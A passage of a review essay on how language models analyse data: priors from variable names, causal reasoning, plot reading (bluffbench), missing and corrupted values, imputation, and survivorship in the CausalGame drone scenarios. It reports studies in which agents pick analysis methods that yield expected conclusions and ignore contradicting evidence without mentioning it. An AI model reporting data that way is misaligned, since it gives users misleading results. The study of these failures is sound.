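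Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested how much names help five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, predict numbers in 20 scientific datasets after seeing a few examples. With five examples, correct names raised the median R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) by 0.34 compared with no names. When the same names were on the wrong columns, the gain was only 0.05, and names from an unrelated field made the predictions slightly worse. With 100 examples, even correct names added only 0.04. Names therefore helped most when data were scarce and the names were correct. In further tasks based on physical formulas, four of the five models relied on the names at first and moved towards the data as contradictory examples accumulated, much as a sensible analyst would. However, all these tasks tested prediction, which a model can do well without knowing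 what causes what.

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) took causal questions from CLadder and replaced names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2, leaving the probabilities unchanged. On questions about the effects of interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 62% to 54%, and the accuracy of nine larger models fell nearly as much. The small models' accuracy fell most on familiar topics, by 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking.

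Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning when placeholders replace the variable names. They argue that placeholders don't make every question harder, because accuracy did not fall on questions that asked only about associations. But the models had answered only 51% of those yes-or-no questions correctly with the original names, about the same as guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall.

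The larger models also had to give their answer without any reasoning. Yu and Zhou tried prompts that set out the steps, but these narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the smaller models' scores on the original questions. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked more than 20 models about two independent causes of one effect, using either real names or random strings, and sometimes added irrelevant text. Reasoning step by step made many of the models more robust to these changes. Current agents usually reason at length before they answer, so their losses may be smaller than those in Caliper.

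### Labels on a drink and a vaccine

The drink experiment by Du and colleagues produced these verdicts:

| Name of the drink | True effect in the data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
| UltraSugar | beneficial | harmful | harmful | beneficial |
| HealthPlus | harmful | beneficial | beneficial | beneficial |
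| UltraSugar | harmful | harmful | harmful | beneficial |

Each model was right in two of the four cases, so their accuracy scores were the same, but they failed in different ways. GPT-4o and Gemini followed the drink's name, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. Claude may have failed to adjust for confounding. If health-conscious people drank more of it and were healthier for other reasons, the drink would look beneficial until the model adjusted for health awareness. Claude may also have tended to give favourable answers whatever the data. A neutral name might have helped GPT-4o and Gemini, but it would not have corrected either of these problems in Claude.

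Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, ran a similar experiment on medicine, elections and geopolitics, with newer agents and far more runs (1,800). In the medical task, the agents analysed 20,000 simulated health records to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or X, and kept the data the same. The simulated exposure was harmful, and a correct analysis finds that it multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.8 to 1.9. The records also included follow-up visits and medication use, both measured after the exposure. Adjusting for these hides some of the harm, which is the same kind of mistake as adjusting for blood pressure measured after treatment.

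Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently found the exposure harmful when it was labeled alcohol, but not when it was labeled vaccination. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts didn't depend on the label in this task, but did somewhat in the election task. Opus 4.8 settled on adjusting for the later variables in 66% of the vaccination runs and only 6% of the alcohol runs. Gemini did so in 8% of the vaccination runs, so the choice of variables doesn't explain most of its verdicts.

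Because there are good reasons to doubt that vaccines cause throat cancer, an analyst may fairly demand stronger evidence for that claim than for the same claim about alcohol. But this doesn't justify choosing a method because it gives the expected answer. To test whether agents do this, Yang made a second set of data in which the exposure had no effect but adjusting for the later variables made it look harmful. In the first set, GLM-5.2 preferred the faulty adjustment in 72% of vaccination runs and 40% of alcohol runs. In the second, it preferred that adjustment in 20% of alcohol runs and no vaccination runs. In both sets, the mistake was more common under the label for which it supported the expected answer. However, Opus 4.8 avoided the faulty adjustment under both labels in the second set, and Yang calls the overall evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive.

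Clearer instructions reduced the problem. When Yang told GLM-5.2 to estimate the total effect of the exposure and pointed out that the later variables came after it, the agent found harm in 46% of the vaccination runs, up from 12%, but still found harm in all of the alcohol runs. An agent can also take its expectations from the user. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned opposing beliefs to agents, which then reported different and often opposite conclusions from the same data.

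### Hiding the names of genes

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents follow biological data that contradict what they know. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, such as which gene identifies a given cell type. Three Claude models answered correctly 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. When Zhang and Li edited the files so that the evidence pointed to a different option, the Claude agents chose that option in only 61% of runs.

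For ten of the questions, Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The agents then followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could therefore analyse the data well enough to find the new answer, and their knowledge of the genes had probably stopped them from giving it. The codes also removed useful clues about meaning, so this may not be the whole explanation.

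A careful biologist might reasonably distrust a file that contradicts well-established biology, but would report the contradiction. Most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned one. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the three models, followed the reversed evidence most often (72%), while Sonnet 5, which answered every original question correctly, did so least often (52%). With only three models this could be chance, but it is the pattern we would expect if stronger prior knowledge makes an agent less responsive to the data.

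### Bluffbench

The bluffbench test, from the data analysis software company Posit, measures the simpler skill of describing what a plot shows. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) asked models to write code for a plot, showed them the resulting image and asked them to interpret it. Nothing in the request suggested that the data might be unusual.

For the hardest condition, Couch and Altman secretly altered 11 datasets well known from teaching and software examples. In the original data for one of them, mtcars, more powerful cars travel fewer miles per gallon. Couch and Altman subtracted each car's horsepower from the highest horsepower in the dataset, so the most powerful car now had the lowest figure and the plotted trend sloped upwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a downward slope. Across all 11 datasets, with three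 attempts at each, the models were right only about one time in ten.

The second condition is closer to ordinary work, since few users secretly alter famous datasets. It uses 13 invented datasets whose variable names suggest a relationship that the data contradict. In one, the columns are weekly study hours and exam scores. The scores have almost no overall correlation with study time, but they jump for students who study between 20 and 25 hours. In the answers that Couch and Altman quote, all three models identified that group, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that more study went with slightly better scores on average. The models scored between 50% and 65% in this condition.

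The models can read plots accurately, so poor plot reading does not explain their mistakes. In the third condition of *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (Altman and Couch, 2026), the data have neutral names such as x and y, which give the models little reason to expect any particular pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85% and GPT-5.2 100%. When Altman and Couch gave the models only the finished image, without having them write the code, the scores were 100%, 87% and 97%. The image-only scores seem to concern the neutral plots, so they don't show whether seeing only the image would prevent mistakes about the altered datasets.

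Altman and Couch tried several ways to make the models report what they saw:

- **Private notes.** The model first described the visual elements of the plot to itself, ignoring the axis labels and anything it knew about the subject, and then wrote its answer.
- **Extended thinking.** Claude Opus 4.5 could reason for up to 2,000 tokens before answering, in addition to writing the notes.
- **An intermediary model.** A second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, described the plot without using the labels and passed its description to the first.
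- **A prefilled answer.** The researchers inserted the intermediary's description at the start of the main model's own reply.

None of these raised accuracy on the altered datasets. In one dataset, altered so that larger diamonds cost less, the intermediary correctly described a downward trend, but the main model received this description and still reported that larger diamonds cost more. Prefilling appeared to raise the score, but mostly because the grader credited the inserted text, which the model then ignored.

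The private notes did raise accuracy to 92% on the invented datasets. This suggests that models overrode a general expectation about studying more easily than a specific memory of a famous dataset. Altman and Couch want a model that either revises its expectation or questions the plot. They did not want to tell agents to ignore labels altogether, because an analyst needs them, as the kidney stone and blood pressure examples show.

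### The rise from 9% to 73%

By June 2026 the picture had changed. Couch and Altman (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, list the models that set a new record on the altered datasets:

| Model | Released | Score on altered datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
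| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

These percentages match a test of 33 answers, or 11 datasets with three attempts each. If so, the best score rose from 3 correct answers to 24, which is far too large a rise to be chance, but the top two models are only two answers apart. Fable 5's score is also lower than it should be, because on nearly all the cases it failed, a biology safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Couch and Altman expect that a human data scientist would score close to 100%.

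Better vision can explain only a little of this, since GPT-5.2 read every neutral plot correctly and still scored 33% on the altered data. The later models may have become better at trusting a plot over their expectations. Their training data may also have included text about bluffbench, a possibility Couch and Altman raised, because the test and several articles about it had been public since November 2025. A model trained on a description of the reversed horsepower column in mtcars would be more likely to check for it.

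The timing suggests that exposure is not the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 nearly tripled the previous record, and it came out within weeks of the first article, probably too soon to have trained on it. But the largest jump, from 39% to 67%, came six months after publication, when exposure was much more likely.

New tasks are better evidence, and in July 2026 Posit reported pilot trials of some it had tried while developing a successor to the test. The first trials used the same trick in longer and more realistic sessions. The developers were surprised that it broadly failed to fool the current models, and wrote that this "somewhat alleviated" their fear that models had memorised the test. They then reversed the trick by asking a model to transform the data itself and showing it a plot altered to look as if the transformation had never happened. The models reliably remarked on this. A model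 that had only memorised the published examples would probably have failed here. Neither result rules out exposure entirely, since a model could also have learned from the articles to be suspicious of plots in general. The report gives no scores or number of runs.

The gene experiment shows that the improvement has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the table, but it followed the reversed evidence in only 59% of runs. This may be because the two tests ask different kinds of questions. Bluffbench asks what a plot shows, so an answer from memory is plainly wrong. The gene experiment asks which gene identifies a type of cell, which sounds like a question about biology, so an agent can answer from memory without seeming to ignore the data. Scientists usually ask about the world rather than about a plot, so the gene experiment is probably the better guide to how agents behave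 in research.

Posit's June and July articles seem to conflict about long sessions. In June, Couch and Altman wrote that even the most capable models still struggled to notice counterintuitive patterns in long, messy conversations. In July, the developers reported that contradicting a model's expectations no longer fooled it in such conversations. The June article mentions unpublished tests, so it may already have been referring to the successor, bluffbench2, which tests for subtle flaws in the data and on which the best models score only 16%. The developers attribute those failures mainly to limited vision, because the same models usually report the flaws once they are slightly more visible. If so, the remaining difficulty in long sessions has less to do with expectations than the June article implied. Both articles advise against highly autonomous data analysis, and Posit made its own product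 less autonomous for the same reason.

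## Missing, imputed and corrupted values

In bluffbench, the models overlooked evidence that was in the plots. When values are missing, the evidence may not be in the dataset at all, so an agent has to reason about how the data arose. Most tests measure whether a model notices missing values or fills them in accurately. The right analysis often depends on why the values are missing, but very few tests measure whether a model can work that out.

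### An income survey with 25 blanks

Suppose a survey asks 100 people about their income. Fifty earn 20,000 a year and fifty earn 80,000, so the true mean is 50,000. All the low earners answer, but half of the high earners leave the question blank. The mean of the 75 reported incomes is then (50 × 20,000 + 25 × 80,000) / 75 = 40,000. The missing incomes are missing not at random, because the chance of a blank depends on the income itself. A bigger survey with the same pattern would have a narrower margin of error but would still give a mean of 40,000.

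In another imaginary town, two thirds of people earn 20,000 and one third earn 80,000. Everyone answers the survey, but a computer fault deletes a random quarter of the answers. The true mean there is 40,000, but the dataset will look much the same, with about 50 low incomes, 25 high ones and 25 blanks. An analyst cannot work out from the dataset alone which town it came from. More generally, *Modeling competence development in the presence of selection bias* explains that for every model that treats values as missing not at random, there is another that treats them as missing at random and fits the observed data equally well.

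A short formula shows what the analyst lacks. If m is the mean income of the 25 people who did not answer, the mean of all 100 is

0.75 × 40,000 + 0.25 × m

The dataset supplies every number here except m.

Extra columns can help an analyst fill in missing values, but they can't show whether the missing values resemble the recorded ones. Suppose the survey also records occupation, all the low earners are clerks, and all the high earners are managers. Only managers then left their income blank. An analyst who fills in 80,000 for each of them gets the correct mean of 50,000 if they earn the same as the managers who answered. But the table would look the same if those 25 managers earned 200,000 each, and the true mean would then be 80,000. Statistical tests have the same limit. Little's test, which *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* describes, checks only whether the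 gaps are consistent with values missing completely at random. It could show that managers skip the question more often than clerks, but not whether the richest managers skip it most.

### Asking about the survey and varying the assumption

The most useful thing an analyst can do is ask how the data were collected. Someone who ran the survey may know that a server failed, or that the form let people skip questions they found intrusive. They may also be able to call some of the 25 people. If ten answer and all earn 80,000, the computer fault is no longer a plausible explanation.

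If nobody can find out more, the analyst can run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions about the missing values. *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions* does this for a trial of an internet-based programme on alcohol. It uses a number δ, the difference between the mean of the unobserved values and the mean of the observed ones. The data do not determine δ, so the analysts choose plausible values from their knowledge of the subject. In the income survey, the overall mean is 40,000 + 0.25 × δ:

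| Assumption about the 25 people | Their mean income | δ | Mean of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are low earners | 20,000 | −20,000 | 35,000 |
| They resemble those who answered | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Half are high earners | 50,000 | +10,000 | 42,500 |
| All are high earners | 80,000 | +40,000 | 50,000 |

If everyone earns either 20,000 or 80,000, the true mean must lie between 35,000 and 50,000. That range is wide, and the true mean in this example is at one end of it. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes to narrow such ranges by having language models extract relevant information from text, without assuming that this information is accurate enough to replace the missing values.

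The analyst can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose a council will act only if the mean income is above 45,000. For the council to act, the 25 people would need a mean above 60,000, so more than two thirds of them would have to be high earners. Someone who knows the town might be able to judge whether that is likely, even if they could not guess δ.

Another approach is to assume how the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* gives the example of assuming that each drop of 0.1 in quality of life doubles that chance. It warns that results can be very sensitive to such assumptions, which nobody can test. In a trial, the assumptions matter most when they differ between the groups. For instance, people whom the alcohol programme has urged to drink less may have more reason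 than the control group to hide a relapse.

*When Listwise Deletion Works* (2026) argues that whether to delete incomplete rows depends on what causes the gaps, so knowing the type of missingness is not enough to decide. Suppose an analyst wants to know how savings rise with income. If high earners tend to hide their income, deleting the incomplete rows need not distort the answer, because the analyst can still estimate savings at high incomes from the people who reported theirs. But if people with large savings tend to hide their income, deletion can distort the answer, even though the incomes are then missing at random because the dataset records savings.

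### RADAR's damaged tables

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested whether models can analyse tables that contain errors and gaps. Twelve data science experts supplied clean public tables and 53 questions about them. A team of experts then wrote programs that compute the answers and others that damage the tables. The paper illustrates the five kinds of damage mainly with taxi rides and a question about the average fare per mile:

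- **Missing data:** a ride has no distance.
- **Bad values:** a fare is −1, or a cell contains the word "TEST".
- **Outliers:** a short ride costs 10,000 dollars.
- **Inconsistent formatting:** the same weight appears as "22 lbs" and "22 pounds".
- **Inconsistent logic:** a ride ends before it starts.

The damage affects at most 10% of the rows but always makes the obvious calculation fail or give a wrong answer. The program also produces a repaired table, which is used to calculate the correct answer. Gu and colleagues varied the length and width of the tables to generate 2,980 table-question pairs, some with undamaged tables for comparison. The scores below come from a subset of 313 pairs whose tables each have ten columns and about 8,000 tokens. The models could run Python code.

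| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 51% | 55% | 83% | 79% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 38% | 42% | 60% | 74% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74% | 55% | 65% | 74% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 40% | 47% | 65% | 64% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 21% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 14% |

Averaged over the five kinds of damage, o4-mini's score fell from 100% to 62%. The 59% drop that the paper's introduction gives for damaged tables is for inconsistent logic alone. The average fall is large, especially because the models were prompted to watch for all five kinds. But the scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary tables, because the organisers encouraged the experts to design examples that leading models struggle with.

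Gu and colleagues tested the effect of table size with four model configurations on ten of the questions, using tables of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Without code, accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest tables because the models tended to work through the rows one at a time. For the same reason, they did better on wide tables with few rows than on narrow tables with the same number of tokens. With code, accuracy barely changed with table size, so the amount of text doesn't fully explain the models' difficulty with damaged tables.

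With code, o4-mini succeeded in 68% of the cases where the right repair was to delete rows, but in only 45% of those where it had to work out a value from other cells. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 67% and 31%. Gu and colleagues observed that code let models apply generic routines, such as deleting every row with a blank, without identifying what was wrong. Some of the correct answers may therefore have come from such routines.

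No task in RADAR depends on why values are missing. If other cells determine a missing value, the model should restore it; otherwise, it should delete the row. Gu and colleagues chose such tasks so that each would have one correct answer, and they acknowledge that the test leaves out sampling bias and cases with several plausible repairs. In the income survey, a model following this rule would delete the 25 blank rows, and the answer marked as correct would be 40,000.

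### Open and guided prompts on emergency calls

In a smaller study, *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026) examined how much guidance models need to find and repair such flaws. They planted five flaws in 100 records of emergency calls and gave the records and a chart to GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They began with open requests such as "Find all inconsistencies present in the data and fix them." If that failed, they pointed to the relevant columns, and then hinted at the repair. A model given even the open request has been told that something is wrong, so its success is weaker evidence of unprompted detection than success after an ordinary request for a chart would be.

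All four models found the missing value, a blank in a column where every other entry was 1. Only GPT-5 noticed without guidance that one call had two different times, 15:39:04 in its description and 16:39:04 in the time column. It was also the only one to notice that different places had the same coordinates. Guidance helped the other three recognise a corrupted postcode, 19044-A, but did not help them find the conflicting locations.

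No model working alone correctly repaired the blank, despite guidance that the value should match the rest of the column. The repair only required typing a 1 into a cell, so the failure may have had more to do with how the chat products edited files than with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote "Unknown" instead. Kashireddy and colleagues counted this as an error, but it could be a reasonable entry when nobody knows why a value is missing.

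They also divided the work among five agents, with one each to detect flaws, review them, plan repairs, carry out the repairs and check the result. GPT-4o and GPT-4 now filled in the 1, which the change log recorded as the column's median. Kashireddy and colleagues point out that this worked only because the column was constant. The same method would put 20,000 in every blank of the income survey and lower the estimated mean from 40,000 to 35,000. The checking agent was of some use, since it flagged the loss when Claude deleted the whole row with the bad postcode. But the study had only one example of each flaw, so it can't show how often any of this happens.

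### Imputed cholesterol in bluffbench2

Posit's bluffbench2, released in July 2026, comes closer to testing whether agents detect flaws unprompted. An agent loads a dataset into the statistical language R and makes a few ordinary plots and tables for a user. The user then requests a plot that reveals a flaw in the data, without mentioning the flaw. The flaws are of kinds that occur in real work, such as stuck sensors, swapped columns, mixed units and incorrectly joined tables.

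In one example, a medical study has cholesterol values from several sites, but one site's values are imputed, meaning that someone filled in estimates for missing measurements. On the plot, the imputed points lie exactly on a straight line among the scattered real ones. They make the relationship look tighter than it is and add apparent evidence where nobody took a measurement. A careful analyst would mark them as missing again and then ask why that site had no measurements.

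An agent earns a full point if it mentions the flaw when it presents the plot, and half a point if it mentions it only after the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?" Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 16%. Because of the half points, a score of 16% could mean that an agent reported 16% of the flaws unprompted and no others, or that it reported 32%, all after the follow-up question.

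The developers cite cases such as the cholesterol plot to argue that the failures come mainly from limited vision. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently noticed the suspicious points in an earlier version of that plot, where they formed a denser cluster. This is good evidence that noticing the points depends on how they appear in the plot, but an agent with R can also check the data numerically. Fitting a line to each site separately would show that one site has no scatter. Better vision would help, but so would a habit of running such checks. The developers also mention that models tend to act as if the analysis were going smoothly.

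The models sometimes added fitted lines and confidence bands without being asked, and they seemed much less likely to notice the flaw when they did. A fitted line can hide points that lie along it, and it also draws attention to the overall trend. However, the models chose when to add a line, so some of the difference could come from which models add lines or which datasets they add them to. Giving the same models the same plots with and without a line would show whether the line itself makes the flaw harder to notice.

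### Filling in the gaps

Several studies have tested language models as imputers. The researchers point out the gaps and ask the model to fill them, which is a different skill from noticing why values are missing. Accurate guesses are also not enough for a good analysis. If 70% of a group would answer "yes", filling every blank with "yes" is right 70% of the time but makes those people look unanimous. Drawing "yes" at random with 70% probability is right only 58% of the time, but it preserves the disagreement.

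Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, therefore judged imputations by the analyses they led to. In their main experiment, they removed half the answers to 140 questions from American opinion surveys, filled them in by various methods and estimated how each answer related to political ideology. They then checked how often the 95% confidence interval contained the value from the full data, which should happen about 95% of the time:

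| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting incomplete rows | 96% | 91% | 89% |
| MICE, a standard statistical method | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b with 100 example respondents | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b without examples | 76% | 65% | 78% |

When given examples, the language model had a typical error close to that of MICE, but its intervals contained the full-data value less often. Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the experiment many times for two questions with another language model and traced such misses to biased estimates, not to overly narrow intervals. The language model also did worse on some topics, such as race and gender, and took about 15 minutes per run on specialised hardware, while the statistical methods took a few seconds. When values were missing not at random, the intervals from all four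 methods contained the full-data value less than 95% of the time. Holtdirk and colleagues note that statistical imputation then relies on an assumption that the data cannot verify, while a language model relies on outside knowledge that is equally unverifiable. They suggest using language models to propose scenarios for a sensitivity analysis rather than to produce the main estimate.

Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, measured the accuracy of the filled-in values and got a more favourable result. On 20 public datasets with 20% of the values missing not at random, Gemini 3.0 Flash had an average error of 0.31, compared with 0.42 for the best conventional method. But on nine artificial datasets, the conventional method MICE beat the language models. The researchers had asked a Gemini model to name the 20 public datasets, reasoning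 that it would name ones from its training data. The advantage may therefore come partly from memory, or from meaningful column names, which a model can use even for a dataset that was not in its training data. Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the language models did not beat the conventional methods on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which are also widely available. Hiding the column names of the public datasets would help to separate these two explanations.

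A good average can also hide errors that cancel out. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, used a survey of 946 Florida residents about preparing for Hurricane Milton and simulated the non-random loss of whole blocks of answers. Their best language model method had a typical error of 1.44, slightly lower than the 1.50 of the next-best method, and almost no bias overall. However, the language models systematically guessed too low for people with several vulnerabilities, such as a low income combined with a disability, and errors in the other direction offset this in the average. An official who relied on the overall figure would be wrong about the people a disaster survey most needs to reach.

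### Tests that come close to asking why

A missing value can itself be informative. Doctors order certain blood tests only when they are worried, so the absence of a test can suggest that a patient is stable. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested whether language models use this clue. They gave Qwen-3 models the laboratory results of 500 emergency patients in a coronary care unit and asked for each patient's risk of dying in hospital. The table shows the models' log-loss, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower is better, and answering 50% for every patient would give 0.69. The columns give model size in billions of parameters.

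| Information about unmeasured tests | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.07 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Listed as "Not measured" | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Listed, with a request to infer what the gaps might mean | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Listed, with an explanation of what the gaps mean | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Listing the missing tests made almost no difference. Asking the models to work out what the gaps meant made the two largest models worse, while explaining the meaning improved all four. The models could apparently use the explanation but not work it out themselves. The explanation linked missing tests with stable patients, so some of the improvement may have come from the models lowering their estimates of death risk for everyone. A control that only told them to expect fewer deaths would show how much. The models are also small by current standards.

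*SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Six models with Python answered 84% of questions about data quality correctly. One kind of question concerns values that are missing because of the outcome. *SleuthBench* moves rows with extreme outcomes into a new category, whose neutral name hides that it means "unknown". For example, this category might replace the weather label for the busiest hours in a table of bike rentals.

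In the technical wording of the question, the model is told that one category stands for missing values and must identify which category shows "target-dependent missingness". In the everyday wording, it must only say whether the outcomes in any category stand out. Either way, a model can find the answer by comparing the average outcome of each category, without considering why the labels are missing. The paper gives no separate score for this kind of question. The missing labels depend on an outcome that the table records, so they are technically missing at random. Deleting those rows could still distort an analysis of the outcome, as in the example of people with large savings, but the question does not cover how to handle them.

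No public test appears to require an agent to name the type of missingness without a hint, or to choose between deletion and imputation and justify the choice. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), which applies the statistical theory of imputation to language models, leaves the types of missingness to future work. Such a test is difficult partly because the table alone does not determine the right answer, so the test has to include information about how the data arose. The income survey could serve as a template. Two versions would contain the same 75 recorded incomes, one with a note that a server fault had deleted a random quarter of the answers, and the other with a note that many respondents had called the income question intrusive. An agent should report a mean of about 40,000 for the first version and a range for the second. Without any note, it should give a range and ask how the survey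 was run.

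## Survivorship in a drone design game

Missing values leave blanks in a table, but survivorship bias removes whole cases, so the table can still look complete. The standard example is a story about bombers in the Second World War. American officers supposedly wanted to add armour where returning planes had the most holes, and the statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found little evidence for the most dramatic details. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a reprint of the wartime memoranda, estimated how vulnerable planes were but did not advise the military. However, Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later confirmed the central idea. The military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes,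 while Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits fell evenly over the planes. Suppose 100 planes are hit in the engine and another 100 in an equally large part of the fuselage. If 40 of the first group and 5 of the second crash, the returning planes will show 60 engine hits and 95 fuselage hits. Armour on the fuselage could then prevent at most 5 of the 45 losses.

### The rules of the game

*CausalGame*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026, gives agents a similar problem. An agent designs drones to survive a flight through a hostile canyon, choosing how much protection to give seven parts: the engine, wings, body, cockpit, antenna, camera and gun. A hidden structural causal model determines which drones survive. According to CausalGame's *Documentation*, the agent may test 200 drones in up to ten batches, but it sees damage only on the survivors. In most scenarios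 it also receives records of earlier flights. It then submits a written explanation and a single design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones. In 13 of the 14 scenarios, the design needs a 75% survival rate to win.

Six scenarios concern the antenna. Seven others draw on a historical mistake about cholera, described in *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university that led the project. In the 1850s, William Farr noticed that Londoners on higher ground died of cholera less often and concluded that altitude itself protected them. In fact, the water in the lower districts was contaminated. In the game, drones fail more often at low altitude, which suggests that they need a better engine. The actual cause is electromagnetic interference, which is stronger in the low zones and does not appear in the initial data. The best design has a signal filter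 and a shield, an eighth part available only in these scenarios. The remaining scenario adds noise to the measurements and changes the weather before the final flight.

### Why a working antenna is dangerous

A working antenna sends signals that help the enemy find the drone. Storms can destroy the antenna, which silences the drone and makes it much safer. Suppose 80 of 100 flights meet a storm, 95% of silent drones survive, and 30% of drones with a working antenna survive. The survival rates are invented, but the share of storms comes from the game's equations. The table shows what happens if armour on the antenna saves it in none, half or all of the storms.

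| Antenna armour | Silent drones | Drones with a working antenna | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80, of which 76 survive | 20, of which 6 survive | 82 |
| Moderate | 40, of which 38 survive | 60, of which 18 survive | 56 |
| Heavy | 0 | 100, of which 30 survive | 30 |

An agent that starts with moderate armour sees 56 surviving drones, 38 of them with a wrecked antenna. It does not see the damage to the 44 lost drones, 42 of which had a working antenna. If it treats the wrecked antennas as a weakness and adds armour, survival falls from 56% to 30%. If it removes the armour, survival rises to 82%, the optimum the developers calculated for this family of scenarios.

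The records of earlier flights can also mislead an agent by leaving out the drones that were lost. In a replay on the *CausalGame* project page, the records list only drones that survived, all with antenna protection of 20 or 25 on a scale that goes up to 50. They can't show whether the protection helped, because they would look the same if most drones with that much protection had been shot down. The winning agent checked by flying the default design again, and 40% of the drones survived, compared with 100% in the records. It then set the antenna protection to zero, saw 85% survive, and submitted a design with which 92.6% survived. The losing agent never tried a setting below 20. It submitted 40, and 34.4% of its drones survived. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the losing agent was playing a variant with Simpson's paradox, although the page presents both agents as facing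 the same trap.

### What Wald's lesson would advise

MBZUAI compares the antenna scenario to Wald's bombers, and the usual lesson from the bombers points in the right direction. If damage is common among surviving planes, a plane can survive it, so the armour should go elsewhere. An agent that followed this rule would not strengthen the antenna.

The rule is incomplete, however, because it treats damage to the antenna as harmless when it is helpful. An agent that thinks the damage is harmless probably has no reason to lower the antenna's existing protection. It would have one if armour were heavy and had to be saved for the parts that need it, but the game seems to set no limit on total protection, since one of the developers' simple baselines gives every part the maximum.

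Wald's fuller reasoning can fill this gap by comparing the damage on survivors with the damage expected across all planes. In the example with moderate armour, storms wreck 40% of all antennas, but 68% of the survivors have wrecked ones. An analyst who could estimate the 40%, for instance from weather records, would see that drones with wrecked antennas survive more often. Casselman describes Wald as assuming that hits do not improve a plane's chances, and the analyst would still have to drop that assumption.

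Language models have almost certainly read about Wald, since the story is widely told online. The game also keeps most of the story's outward features, including aircraft, enemy fire, damage visible only on survivors and a choice of where to add armour. Recognising the textbook example should therefore have been unusually useful here. Agents that still fail probably know about survivorship bias but may not connect it with a game whose instructions never mention it. They may also be looking at the records of protection settings, to which a rule about bullet holes does not directly apply. Counting how many agents mention Wald or survivorship, and checking what they do next, would help to separate these explanations. It would also help to interpret the successes, because an agent could leave the antenna unprotected just by remembering Wald's story.

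In one successful run, gpt-oss-120b seems to have combined prior knowledge with testing. It first raised the antenna's protection to 20, and 6 of 10 drones survived. It then hypothesized that the antenna's signals were giving the drones away. When it lowered the protection to zero, 17 of 20 survived. Its final design had a survival rate of 82.5%. Batches this small are weak evidence of a difference, so the choice of zero probably also drew on general knowledge that antennas emit signals, although the model tested the idea before relying on it.

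### Scores of 30 models

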